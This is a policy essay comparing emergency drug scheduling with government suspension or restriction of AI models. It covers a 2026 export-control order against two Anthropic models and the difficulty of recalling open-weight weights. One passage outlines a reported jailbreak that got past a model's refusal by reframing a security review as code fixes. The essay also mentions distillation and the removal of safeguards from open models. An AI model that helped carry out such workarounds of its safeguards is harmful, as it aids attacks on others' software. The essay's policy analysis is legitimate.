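# Whether emergency listing can work for AI capabilities that spread on release

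## How emergency listing works, and why AI models are different

A control list is a legal list of substances, goods or technologies that are subject to standing prohibitions or licence duties. A *listing* adds an item, or a whole class of items, to the list. The legislature writes the prohibitions once, and an agency can then extend them to new items without a new law. Drug, chemical and export controls all use such lists. In the United States, the Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five schedules. The strictest, schedule I, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use.

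An *emergency listing* (or provisional listing) takes effect quickly on limited evidence and lapses unless the authority confirms it by a set date. Legislatures allow it because the ordinary route is slow. Section 811 of title 21 of the United States Code, *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules* (2024), requires the Attorney General to ask the Secretary of Health and Human Services for a scientific and medical evaluation before starting proceedings to control a drug. Between them, the two officials weigh eight factors, including the drug's pharmacology, its pattern of abuse and its tendency to cause dependence. The Secretary's view on the science binds the Attorney General, who cannot control the drug if the Secretary recommends against it. The rulemaking begins only after this step, on a formal record and with an opportunity for a hearing. The Secretary has "a reasonable time" to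 respond, with no fixed deadline, while a new drug can reach every state within a year or two.

An authority that learned of a dangerous ability in a new AI model might well want to use emergency listing too, so that it could act within weeks and decide later whether to make the listing permanent. How well that would work for AI depends on why it works for drugs.

### The temporary scheduling order

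The American version is the temporary scheduling order. Subsection (h) of the same section gives the Attorney General the power to issue one, and a federal regulation lets the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) exercise that power (reproduced in FindLaw, 2025).

The agency must first find that temporarily placing the substance in schedule I is necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". It can skip the Secretary's evaluation, and it has to consider only three of the eight factors: the history and current pattern of abuse, the scope and significance of that abuse, and the risk to public health. The agency can use this power on a substance that is in no other schedule, or one that has no approval or exemption in effect under the food and drug law.

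The agency then publishes its intention to issue the order and its grounds in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and notifies the Secretary. It must wait 30 days after both steps before issuing the order. It must consider any comments from the Secretary, but in an emergency listing they are not binding. Once the agency issues the order, the substance has the same status as any other schedule I drug, and the statute exempts the order from judicial review.

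The order expires two years after it is issued. The Attorney General can extend it by up to one year, but only while the slower, ordinary proceedings on the same substance are pending. The temporary order ends when those proceedings end, whether or not they result in a permanent listing.

A temporary listing used to last one year, with an extension of up to six months, until Congress lengthened both periods in July 2012, according to the Drug Enforcement Administration's *National Forensic Laboratory Information System 2011 Annual Report*.

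An example from December 2014 shows roughly how much "limited evidence" is. The Drug Enforcement Administration was making its case for temporarily listing three synthetic cannabinoids, laboratory-made chemicals that imitate the main psychoactive ingredient of marijuana. For one of them, AB-CHMINACA, the agency's *Background Information and Evaluation of ‘Three Factor Analysis’* (2014) cites 586 laboratory reports from 19 states, at least four deaths, several overdoses that needed emergency care, and a study showing that the compound binds to the same brain receptor as related compounds that were already listed. That is far less than a full medical evaluation, but it is evidence of harm that had already happened, in line with the statute, under which the agency must consider actual abuse, diversion and clandestine trade.

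### What a listing did to one family of drugs

A late listing can still work on a drug because a drug is a physical thing that people use up. The 2014 analysis describes a supply chain with many places to intervene. Synthetic cannabinoids arrived as bulk powder from China and other Asian countries by ordinary parcel carrier. Small manufacturers in garages and warehouses applied the powder to dried plant material, and convenience stores, websites and drug paraphernalia shops sold the result as "herbal incense". After a listing, customs officers can seize the powder, and prosecutors can charge the importer, the manufacturer and the shopkeeper. The Attorney General may also list an immediate precursor, the compound from which makers produce the drug directly, without the usual findings or procedure. Because smokers use up the stock, makers have to take these risks each time they replace it.

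Police send drugs to crime laboratories, and the DEA pools the results in the National Forensic Laboratory Information System (NFLIS). The estimated national number of synthetic cannabinoid reports rose from 15 in 2009 to 2,977 in 2010, and 63% of the 2010 reports were of a single compound, JWH-018. On March 1, 2011, the DEA temporarily listed JWH-018 and four similar chemicals. The table adds the estimates for 2011 and those in the NFLIS annual report for 2013. A dash means that no figure is available.

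| Compound | Federal listing | Reports, 2010 | Reports, 2011 | Reports, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JWH-018 | March 2011, temporary | about 1,900 | 3,422 | 364 |
| AM-2201 | July 2012, by Congress | – | 6,315 | 1,256 |
| XLR11 | May 2013, temporary | none | none | 19,243 |
| All synthetic cannabinoids | | 2,977 | – | 35,101 |

Reports of JWH-018 fell by almost nine-tenths between 2011 and 2013, while reports of synthetic cannabinoids as a whole grew nearly twelvefold over the same three years covered by the table. AM-2201, which federal law did not yet name, had overtaken JWH-018 in the year of the emergency listing. After Congress listed AM-2201, XLR11 took over. After the agency listed XLR11, its share of synthetic cannabinoid reports fell from 55% in 2013 to 29% in 2014, NFLIS data show. Both JWH-018 and AM-2201 kept declining through 2015, according to testimony from the Center for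 Substance Abuse Research (2017) at the University of Maryland.

These are counts of what police seized and laboratories tested, so they are a rough guide to supply. JWH-018 reports rose in 2011, although the agency says that seizures dropped soon after the listing. Perhaps the annual figure includes material from before March, or perhaps more laboratories had learned to recognise the compound. A listing also gives police a reason to send samples in, which should raise the count of a listed drug and makes the later fall more convincing. Such a fall may not last. The DEA temporarily listed the hallucinogen 5-MeO-DIPT in 2003 and made the listing permanent in 2004, but reports of it rose nearly 36-fold between 2010 and 2011, for reasons the agency could not explain.

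So the listings probably suppressed the chemicals they named, but they did not suppress synthetic cannabinoids as a group. A small change to a molecule was enough to evade a listing. THJ-2201, one of the three compounds in the December 2014 analysis, differs from AM-2201 by a single atom. Congress had tried to prevent this in July 2012 by listing "cannabimimetic agents", which it defined as drugs that act on the brain's cannabinoid receptor and belong to one of five structural families. All three of the 2014 compounds fell outside that definition.

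New cathinones, stimulants that dealers often sell as "bath salts", replace older ones in much the same way. Gladden, Chavez-Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Notes From the Field*, report that seized or purchased items of one cathinone, eutylone, rose from fewer than 10 in the first half of 2017 to 8,379 in the first half of 2021. By 2022 a newer cathinone was replacing it, and they suggest that moves to control eutylone internationally may have contributed to the shift.

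British data suggest that a listing has the most effect in the country that supplies the drug. Britain has had its own emergency listings since November 2011, and it usually controlled new drugs before China, where much of the supply came from. Rock, Treble and Copeland (2026), in *Legislating novel psychoactive substances*, compared the dates of British, Chinese and United Nations controls with the drugs that toxicologists found in deaths from 2007 to 2022. Declines followed the Chinese controls more closely than the British ones. China banned whole families of synthetic cannabinoids in May 2021, and detections in the study of the compounds it brought under control that year fell from 100 in 2021 to 10 in 2022. Two further detections in 2022 were of a compound whose structure the ban does not cover.

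The study is descriptive, and its authors judged that the controls came too close together in time for a formal statistical test. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a Chinese order could stop the factory, while a British order could punish sellers of a drug that kept arriving in the post. A listing seems to have the most effect in the country where the drug is made, because each new batch has to start there.

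### Three forms of an AI capability

An AI capability, such as the ability to find and exploit flaws in other people's software, can reach the public as a hosted service, a file of model weights or a published method. An emergency listing would work differently in each case.

A hosted model stays on servers that its developer or a chosen cloud provider controls, and customers use it over a network. This makes it easier to restrict than any drug, because one or two known companies hold the entire supply and can cut off some or all customers the same day. An order of June 2026 concerning models from Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, applied to supply of this kind. An order would miss only what has already left the servers, namely answers that customers have saved and other models trained on those answers (a practice called distillation). It would also not stop a rival company from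 building the same ability independently, which is the AI counterpart of AM-2201.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, or basic design, they make up the working system. When a developer publishes the weights, the model becomes an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that such models have "no undo button". Anyone with the file can copy and share it indefinitely, and the developer cannot recall it.

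When customs officers seize a kilogram of a drug, the market is a kilogram short until someone makes more. If they wipe a hard disk holding a copy of a model's weights, any surviving copy can replace it in the time a download takes. JWH-018 faded within a couple of years partly because people smoked the existing supply and makers switched to something else. The Chinese ban relied on the drug market's need for new batches, but a weights file works just as well years after release, and nobody has to go back to the producer for another copy.

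AI models are also easier to modify than drugs. Özcan and colleagues note that a user can remove a model's built-in safeguards, or change its behaviour by further training, at little cost. This produces a different file, so users could easily evade a list entry that names the original, as happened with THJ-2201, but without needing a chemist.

A published method describes how to build or improve a model, for example with a training technique or a way of preparing data. It spreads as quickly as weights do, and it cannot be taken back from readers who have understood it. But someone still has to carry it out to produce a working model. For a large model, that takes data, skilled engineers and a lot of computing power, which is the closest thing AI has to a precursor chemical.

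### How far the comparison holds

The trade in synthetic cannabinoids began with published information that nobody could take back, so the difference between drugs and AI is not simply that drugs are matter and AI is information. *The Spicy Story of Cannabimimetic Indoles* (Howlett, Thomas and Huffman, 2021) gives an inside account of this history, since Huffman's laboratory at Clemson University made the JWH compounds. Researchers at the drug company Sterling were looking for a painkiller and found a family of chemicals that act on the cannabinoid receptor. The company dropped the project in 1990, and its scientists published what they had learned. Huffman's group then made a long series of related compounds and worked out which structural features made them potent. Years later, some of the most potent compounds of this general type were on sale as "Spice" and "K2".

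No listing could have removed those papers from libraries, but the 2011 order still seems to have worked against JWH-018. Anyone following a published recipe also needs starting materials, equipment, some skill, and a way to get the powder to customers, and the law could reach each of these. Suppressing the papers probably would not have achieved much more. The DEA found no mention of AB-CHMINACA or THJ-2201 in the scientific literature from before they appeared on the market, so by 2014 the makers no longer depended on academic chemists to publish each compound first.

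An emergency listing may therefore still work after information has escaped, provided that using the information requires something physical and expensive. A published method for training a large model seems quite similar to a drug recipe in this respect, because it requires computing power that a provisional rule could regulate. The comparison fails for cheap methods. Stripping the safeguards from a model that is already public, for example, requires only a free download and modest hardware, so there may be nothing left to withhold.

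Weights look much harder to regulate because they are the finished product. The training run, which is the counterpart of the clandestine laboratory, is over by the time the file appears. That leaves the machine that runs the model, and the hardware needed depends on the model's size. Özcan and colleagues found that, among the ten text-generating models downloaded most from Hugging Face, the main public repository, in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. A small model runs on an ordinary computer, but the largest need costly specialised hardware, which most people would have to rent. The companies that rent it out are therefore a possible chokepoint, meaning a party that an activity must pass through and that a rule can act on. It is uncertain how useful this would be in practice, because a rented server looks much the same whichever model it runs, whereas a precursor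 chemical in a garage is suspicious in itself.

A second limit is that not everyone has a motive to obey a listing. Sellers of synthetic cannabinoids advertised their products as "legal highs", so a drug lost its selling point when it entered schedule I. This probably explains much of why the market left each listed compound so quickly, since many of the people in it wanted to stay technically within the law. Companies that build products on open-weight models also want to stay within the law, and a listing would presumably change what they do. Someone who wants to use a model to break into a hospital's network has no such motive. Özcan and colleagues mention the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade. A statute carries more weight than a licence, but its enforcers would have the same difficulty finding out who is running which model.

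Two parts of the American procedure look harmless for drugs but much less so for model weights. The first is the 30 days' notice, which gives drug sellers a month to get rid of their stock. For an open-weight model, it would give people a month to download copies. The second is the finding of imminent hazard, which rests on evidence of actual harm. American customs officers first came across these products in November 2008, more than two years before the emergency listing in March 2011. The listing could still be effective that late because supply depended on new shipments. If an authority waits for the equivalent of 586 laboratory reports before it lists a set of weights, copies will already be widespread.

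Some provisions of the drug statute can apply before any harm occurs. The Attorney General can issue a temporary order for a substance that meets the legal definition of an anabolic steroid if the order would help prevent misuse, without finding an imminent hazard. When a company applies for approval of a new medicine that affects the central nervous system and appears open to abuse, the Secretary must pass that information to the Attorney General, who can then learn of the problem before the first lawful sale. Nobody files such an application for a street drug, so street drugs need an emergency procedure that applies after they appear. Like a pharmaceutical company, a large AI developer can be identified and located, and it is the only source of supply as long as the weights stay on its own servers. The remaining question is when, between the training run and the last download, a provisional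 rule can still be effective.

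## Suspending a model that runs on its developer's servers

In June 2026 the United States government did something very close to an emergency listing of two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model but with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong limits on cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 has fewer limits, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations that use it to defend software against attack.

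At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. From then on, the company needed a licence to let any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. They were off by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank that criticised the order. Older Claude models stayed available.

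Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and public access to Fable 5 began to return the next day.

### The legal instrument

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these rules. In an "is informed" letter, BIS tells one company, in confidence, that a particular kind of export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public rulemaking. According to Just Security, BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but usually for dealings with specific customers.

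One of the two powers Lutnick cited comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. This regulation lets the bureau require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The bureau reviews applications with a presumption of denial, so the requirement is close to a ban. The power suits a shipment to a suspicious buyer, but Lutnick applied it to Canadians and Britons as well. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

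The other power is in section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which covers emerging technologies essential to national security. It lets the Secretary set "interim controls", for example by informing a person that an export needs a licence. An export control expert told Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, that the department had never used this power before.

Section 4817 applies to technology that the government has identified through an interagency process. The process must include a public comment period, and officials must consider how far other countries have developed the technology and whether controls would limit its spread. On June 18 four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, contains twelve questions about the order.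 S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. He contrasted "is informed" letters with licence applications, which do go to other departments. That does not really answer the members' question, because the statute seems to require identification before any control, including an interim one.

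Section 4817 also sets no time limit on interim controls, but American export law already has a provisional listing that expires. In *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012), the Bureau of Industry and Security created a temporary category called 0Y521 for emerging technologies that no existing entry covers. An item stays in the category for one year unless the bureau moves it to a permanent entry or extends the listing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) explains that each of the first two extensions lasts a year and requires the government to have proposed an international control. The Departments of Defense and State must agree to each listing, and a public table gives its expiry date.

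Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521 for AI models once it has worked out which technical features concern it. The bureau could then describe a class of models without naming a company. This would have fixed several problems with the June order, but left unclear whether a customer who uses a listed model over the internet receives an export.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Export law probably did cover some of the work inside Anthropic. If a foreign engineer in San Francisco works directly with model weights, the company may be making a "deemed export", a release of controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil. The law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the cleanest fit for export controls, since they are the technology itself. But customers receive a model's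 answers, not its weights, so to apply export controls to them, the Commerce Department had to treat the use of a model as a release of it.

BIS had taken a different view for years. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, it held that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts that BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS authority over remote access, and the bill was still pending in June. The bill's passage in the House suggests that members did not think BIS already had the power, although legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt.

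The department's best argument is probably that people with access to a model can obtain part of its technology through distillation. Anthropic has itself complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories distil its models. The Harvard essay replies that a skilled engineer can also work backwards, with difficulty, from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs. The argument also fits the order badly, because distillation takes a great many queries. That might justify limits on heavy use by particular accounts, but it hardly explains why one Canadian programmer should need a licence.

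A narrower theory would treat the model's answers as the export. Under the regulations, "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack. But Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item they would help develop.

On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that builds tools for lawyers on Anthropic's models, sued the government to have the order set aside. It argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the export statute, and that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which section 4817 bars the Secretary from controlling. (The regulations also exclude published software, but that matters mainly for open-weight models.) Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers in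 Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The suit ended without a ruling on whether access is an export, and Kessler told the House that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal". BIS could therefore try the same theory again, though the same doubts would remain.

### The evidence behind the order

In his letter, Lutnick named a military-intelligence risk but gave no supporting evidence. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic and people who took its side, so it warrants some caution. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. The government learned of their report within three days of the release.

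Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request. Willison (2026) quotes her description of the experiment. The researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added new code with planted flaws, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security problems. The model refused. They then asked it to fix the code, and turned its output into scripts that test the repairs through a manual process of several steps. Anthropic adds that in one case Fable 5 produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

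Weaker models did just as well when Anthropic gave them the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, all found the same flaws. Every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit. Security experts led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, made a similar point in an open letter to the government on June 14. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that they called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They also argued that the order would hurt defenders more than attackers.

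Rozenshtein summarises a very different account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Kessler later said that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI for the Commerce Department. Anthropic says that the centre's researchers tested the original and later safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, which, if true, is hard to reconcile with Sacks's account.

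Perhaps officials worried more about what this jailbreak might lead to than about the jailbreak itself. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and only the safeguards keep users of Fable 5 from the same abilities. The company also expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a range of harmful tasks. An official who heard that researchers had got past the safeguards within days of the release could reasonably ask how much more the technique could unlock.

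But testers could probably have answered that question quickly. Anthropic screens requests with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block anything suspicious, and sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless too. Anthropic believes the Amazon technique got no further than this safety margin. Before shutting the service down, the government could have had its testers try to develop the technique into a working attack that weaker models could not produce.

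Instead of waiting for actual harm, as the DEA does, an AI authority can ask what a model adds to the tools that people already have. On the public evidence, the reported jailbreak added almost nothing. Anthropic has since proposed to score jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how far the user gets beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack the technique works for
- how much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack
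- how easily other people can find it

A developer has an interest in setting a high bar for intervention, but the criteria seem sensible, and a legislature could use them much as the drug statute uses its three factors.

### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, and talks continued for two weeks. The company trained a new classifier against the reported technique and says the technique now fails in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user sees a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days of Fable 5's return that its performance had degraded.

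Anthropic also made broader promises to give the government expanded access to powerful new models before release, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick had set none of these as conditions on June 12. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he mentioned "significant progress" in his letter of June 26 and reserved the right to change the terms.

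If weaker models could do everything described in the Amazon report, the new classifier cannot have reduced the danger to the public by much. The broader promises may have mattered more to the government. If so, the order served partly as bargaining pressure, an uncomfortable use of an emergency power.

### What the suspension cost

Most customers could fall back on Opus 4.8 or a rival's model, so the suspension left them with weaker tools for about two and a half weeks, but others lost more. Legion's developers include Canadians working from Canada, and the company told the court that the harm was "existential" because it could not regain ground lost to competitors. The British government's AI Security Institute lost access while evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

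The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some it needed to fix the fault, from using its best models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, note that up to 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories were born abroad, and conclude that such a ban shuts out most of a laboratory's engineers. This conclusion is probably too strong, since the rule does not apply to citizens or permanent residents, wherever they were born.

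The loss of trust is harder to measure. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and promoted it as a model any business could download and run itself. Sakana, a Japanese company, advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these launches as responses to the order. The order can have changed only the timing and the advertising, because a large model can't be trained overnight. But the advertising suggests that these companies expected customers to care about losing access. If customers do move to open-weight models for this reason, no government will be able to switch off the systems they use.

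### How to write a better suspension order

The June order shows that an authority can list a hosted model after release and make the listing effective the same evening. Restoring access was also fairly simple once the two sides agreed. Because the authority can suspend a model so quickly, it has some time to check its evidence first. It can have testers examine a reported jailbreak for a few days while the developer watches for misuse, and suspend the model at once if the results are bad. Waiting is risky because users keep collecting answers in the meantime, so a report of a universal jailbreak would justify suspending the model before testing.

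Restricting access by nationality was probably the worst choice in the order. As the R Street Institute points out, people sign up with little more than an email address, they can easily disguise their location, and an American user could pass any answer to a foreigner. Anthropic could not apply the rule as written, and foreign agents could have evaded any attempt to enforce it. Lutnick's second letter was more workable because it named the organisations that could have access. A narrower order could restrict only the dangerous function. Fable 5 already sends suspicious security requests to a weaker model, so an authority could require the developer to send all security requests there for a few weeks, without affecting other users. This would not be enough against a universal jailbreak, which defeats the system that sorts the requests.

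The order was also too narrow, because it named two models but left out GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, which could do what the Amazon researchers had shown. Anyone who wanted that ability could switch to one of them at once, whereas users of JWH-018 had to wait for someone to make and import a replacement. An authority should therefore define the ability that concerns it and test comparable models against the same standard. Suspending a hosted model achieves little if a model with public weights already has the ability.

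Equal treatment also protects the authority's credibility. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and some observers saw the June order as further punishment (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Officials also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, but they did so later and by agreement. This doesn't prove retaliation, but outsiders had no good way to rule it out because the evidence was undisclosed and the order applied to only one company.

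There is a case for some secrecy, since publishing a working jailbreak would give it to attackers. The DEA publishes its grounds before it lists a drug, and an AI authority could publish a summary of its findings and give the developer the technical details in confidence. Anthropic did not get those details with the order, and complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. As the House members' questions suggest, such an order should also specify who decides whether to restore access, by what criteria and by when.

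Lutnick imposed the licence requirement "until further notice", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A temporary drug listing lasts two years and a 0Y521 listing lasts one, both too long for a hosted model that competitors may overtake within months. Anthropic had a fix in place in less than three weeks, so an initial period of two to four weeks seems about right, with renewal only for stated reasons. A fixed end date would make the government justify any extension. Without one, customers cannot plan and the developer has to bargain to have the requirement lifted.

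In the same statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### What a suspension cannot recall

Fable 5 was on public sale for three days before the order. If a user saved a working exploit in that time, it would keep working after the suspension until somebody repaired the flaw it used. The suspension may have delayed some repairs, because defenders lost access to the model too.

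Distillation is just as hard to reverse, and Moonshot has faced an accusation that it distilled its Kimi K3 model from Fable.

The developer can at least use its records to find out how much has escaped. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. A suspension order could require a developer to keep such records for longer than usual and search them for the reported technique and for accounts whose heavy, systematic use looks like distillation. It could also require the developer to warn the owners of any software for which the model had produced an exploit. The search would have to start promptly, because the earliest records begin to disappear after 30 days.

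## Restricting a model whose weights are already public

Late on July 27, 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model released up to then. According to *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3，引爆全球开发者社区，登顶“抱抱脸”平台趋势榜榜首* (李, 2026), nearly 3,700 developers were waiting for the download half an hour before it opened. Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and several Western cloud companies had K3 working on their systems the same day. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), written that day, reports that seven companies were already selling access to the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

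The Commerce Department could shut down Fable 5 with one letter because one company controlled the supply. By the morning of July 28, K3 had no such company, so an authority that wanted to list it would first have had to work out who should receive the order.

### How far weights spread

Moonshot posted K3 on Hugging Face, where popular models have very large download counts. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has over 3 million downloads a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026). Alibaba says that people downloaded its Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months (Rai, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, 2026). Between January and mid-August 2026, Google's models had 418 million downloads and Meta's had 227 million.

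These download counts are a poor guide to how many people hold a dangerous model. A company that loads the same model onto new servers every day adds a download every day. Very small models, with under 1 billion parameters (individual weights), account for 83% of all downloads to date, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), and they tend to do routine jobs such as sorting text. Hugging Face also cannot count copies that people pass on through other websites, company networks or hard disks.

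Modified copies are better evidence of spread, because somebody has to obtain a model before changing it. Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen in its August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research. People were adding about 180 to 210 a day. Alibaba's own figure is more than 300,000, perhaps because it includes other sites. Both figures probably miss some models, since Hugging Face relies largely on uploaders to name the model they started from, and somebody evading a ban would leave that out.

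K3 is much harder to copy than most of these models because the download is 1.56 terabytes, which takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second and a day and a half at 100 megabits per second. People have still posted copies. *Kimi K3*, a duplicate of Moonshot's page under the account MIgion9, had only 20 downloads in a month. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a page of compressed versions, links to another full copy under a different account. A takedown order against Moonshot's page would not remove either copy.

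Many of the modified copies are also less safe than the originals. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

### The arithmetic of recall

Suppose that 1,000 people hold independent copies of a model and that the authorities remove each copy with probability 0.99, which is a very generous assumption. The chance that no copy survives is still only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. On average ten copies survive, and anyone who holds one can share it with everybody else. To have even odds of removing all 1,000, the authorities would need to remove each copy with a probability of about 0.9993.

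The result depends heavily on the number of copies. With 100 copies the chance of removing them all is about 37%, and with ten it is about 90%. So recall may be realistic if a developer has shared weights with a few partners, or if a thief has not yet passed them on, but a public release creates too many copies within hours.

Removals of real copies are not independent, because the removal of one copy can make the removal of another more or less likely. If 1,000 copies sit on one website and the owner obeys court orders, they will probably all disappear together. The number of separate holders therefore matters more than the number of files, and a few holders who refuse to comply are enough to defeat a recall. Suppose a single order removes 990 copies with probability 0.99, while ten people keep private copies, each of which the police independently have a 50% chance of finding. The chance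 of removing everything is 0.99 × 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

Both calculations also treat the number of copies as fixed, but people can make new copies during the search, and news of a ban would probably encourage some to do so. Recall is therefore the wrong aim for a late listing. An authority might still reduce how many people use the model or limit what they use it for.

### Why export rules exclude published software

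American export law does little to restrict public weights, because the Export Administration Regulations do not apply to most published software and technology. Under section 734.7, software counts as published once it is available to the public, for example on a website, without restrictions on its further dissemination.

The exclusion exists partly to protect science and free expression. A 1985 presidential directive set a policy of keeping the results of unclassified basic research unrestricted as far as possible, and requiring a licence to publish would raise constitutional problems. Courts have not settled whether weights count as speech, as Vagle notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026). The exclusion is also practical, because export licensing cannot keep an item from particular foreigners once every foreigner can download it.

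In January 2025 the Biden administration applied the same logic to AI. It created a control-list entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. The entry excluded open-weight models and, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if it exceeded the threshold. Each release of a strong open model would therefore have freed some closed models from control. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before it took effect.

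The essay *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the rule for controlling only a narrow class of models and leaving most open development alone. That is accurate, but controlling an American model's published weights would have achieved little unless the government acted before publication. It would achieve even less with K3, which a Chinese company developed and published. An American export rule could stop people from sending copies out of the United States, but anyone abroad could get the same file from China. Just Security adds that export controls on open models do little about misuse in the United States.

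Moonshot's licence raises a minor question about whether K3 counts as published. A company must reach an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it sells access to models and its group earns more than $20 million a year. This probably restricts use, not dissemination, in which case K3 still counts as published. But a developer that limited who may pass the weights on could lose the exclusion for published material. That would be a strange result, because export law would apply less to developers that distribute their models more freely.

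### Websites and cloud companies

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but "only at the right chokepoints". The most obvious chokepoint is the website that distributes the files.

Hugging Face is an American company and would presumably obey an order to remove K3. It could find exact duplicates quickly by comparing each file's digital fingerprint with the original's. Any change to a file changes its fingerprint, so staff would have to look for modified versions by name or by examining them. This would take a lot of work, since the site had more than 2 million public models in 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026).

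A takedown would stop curious people who do not want to search elsewhere, and it would break commercial software that fetches the model automatically. It would not affect anyone who already has the file. It also would not stop people from getting the model from ModelScope (Alibaba's equivalent site in China) or from file-sharing networks with no central operator.

After voluntary removals, users have quickly reposted model files. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, and other users put the same weights back on Hugging Face under a new account. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. In July the news site 404 Media reported that users had saved more than 5,000 of them and moved them to Hugging Face. In both cases, Hugging Face had no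 legal duty to refuse the files. An order that applied to every large site at once would work better, and people who could find the files only on an obscure site would have more reason to worry about hidden malware.

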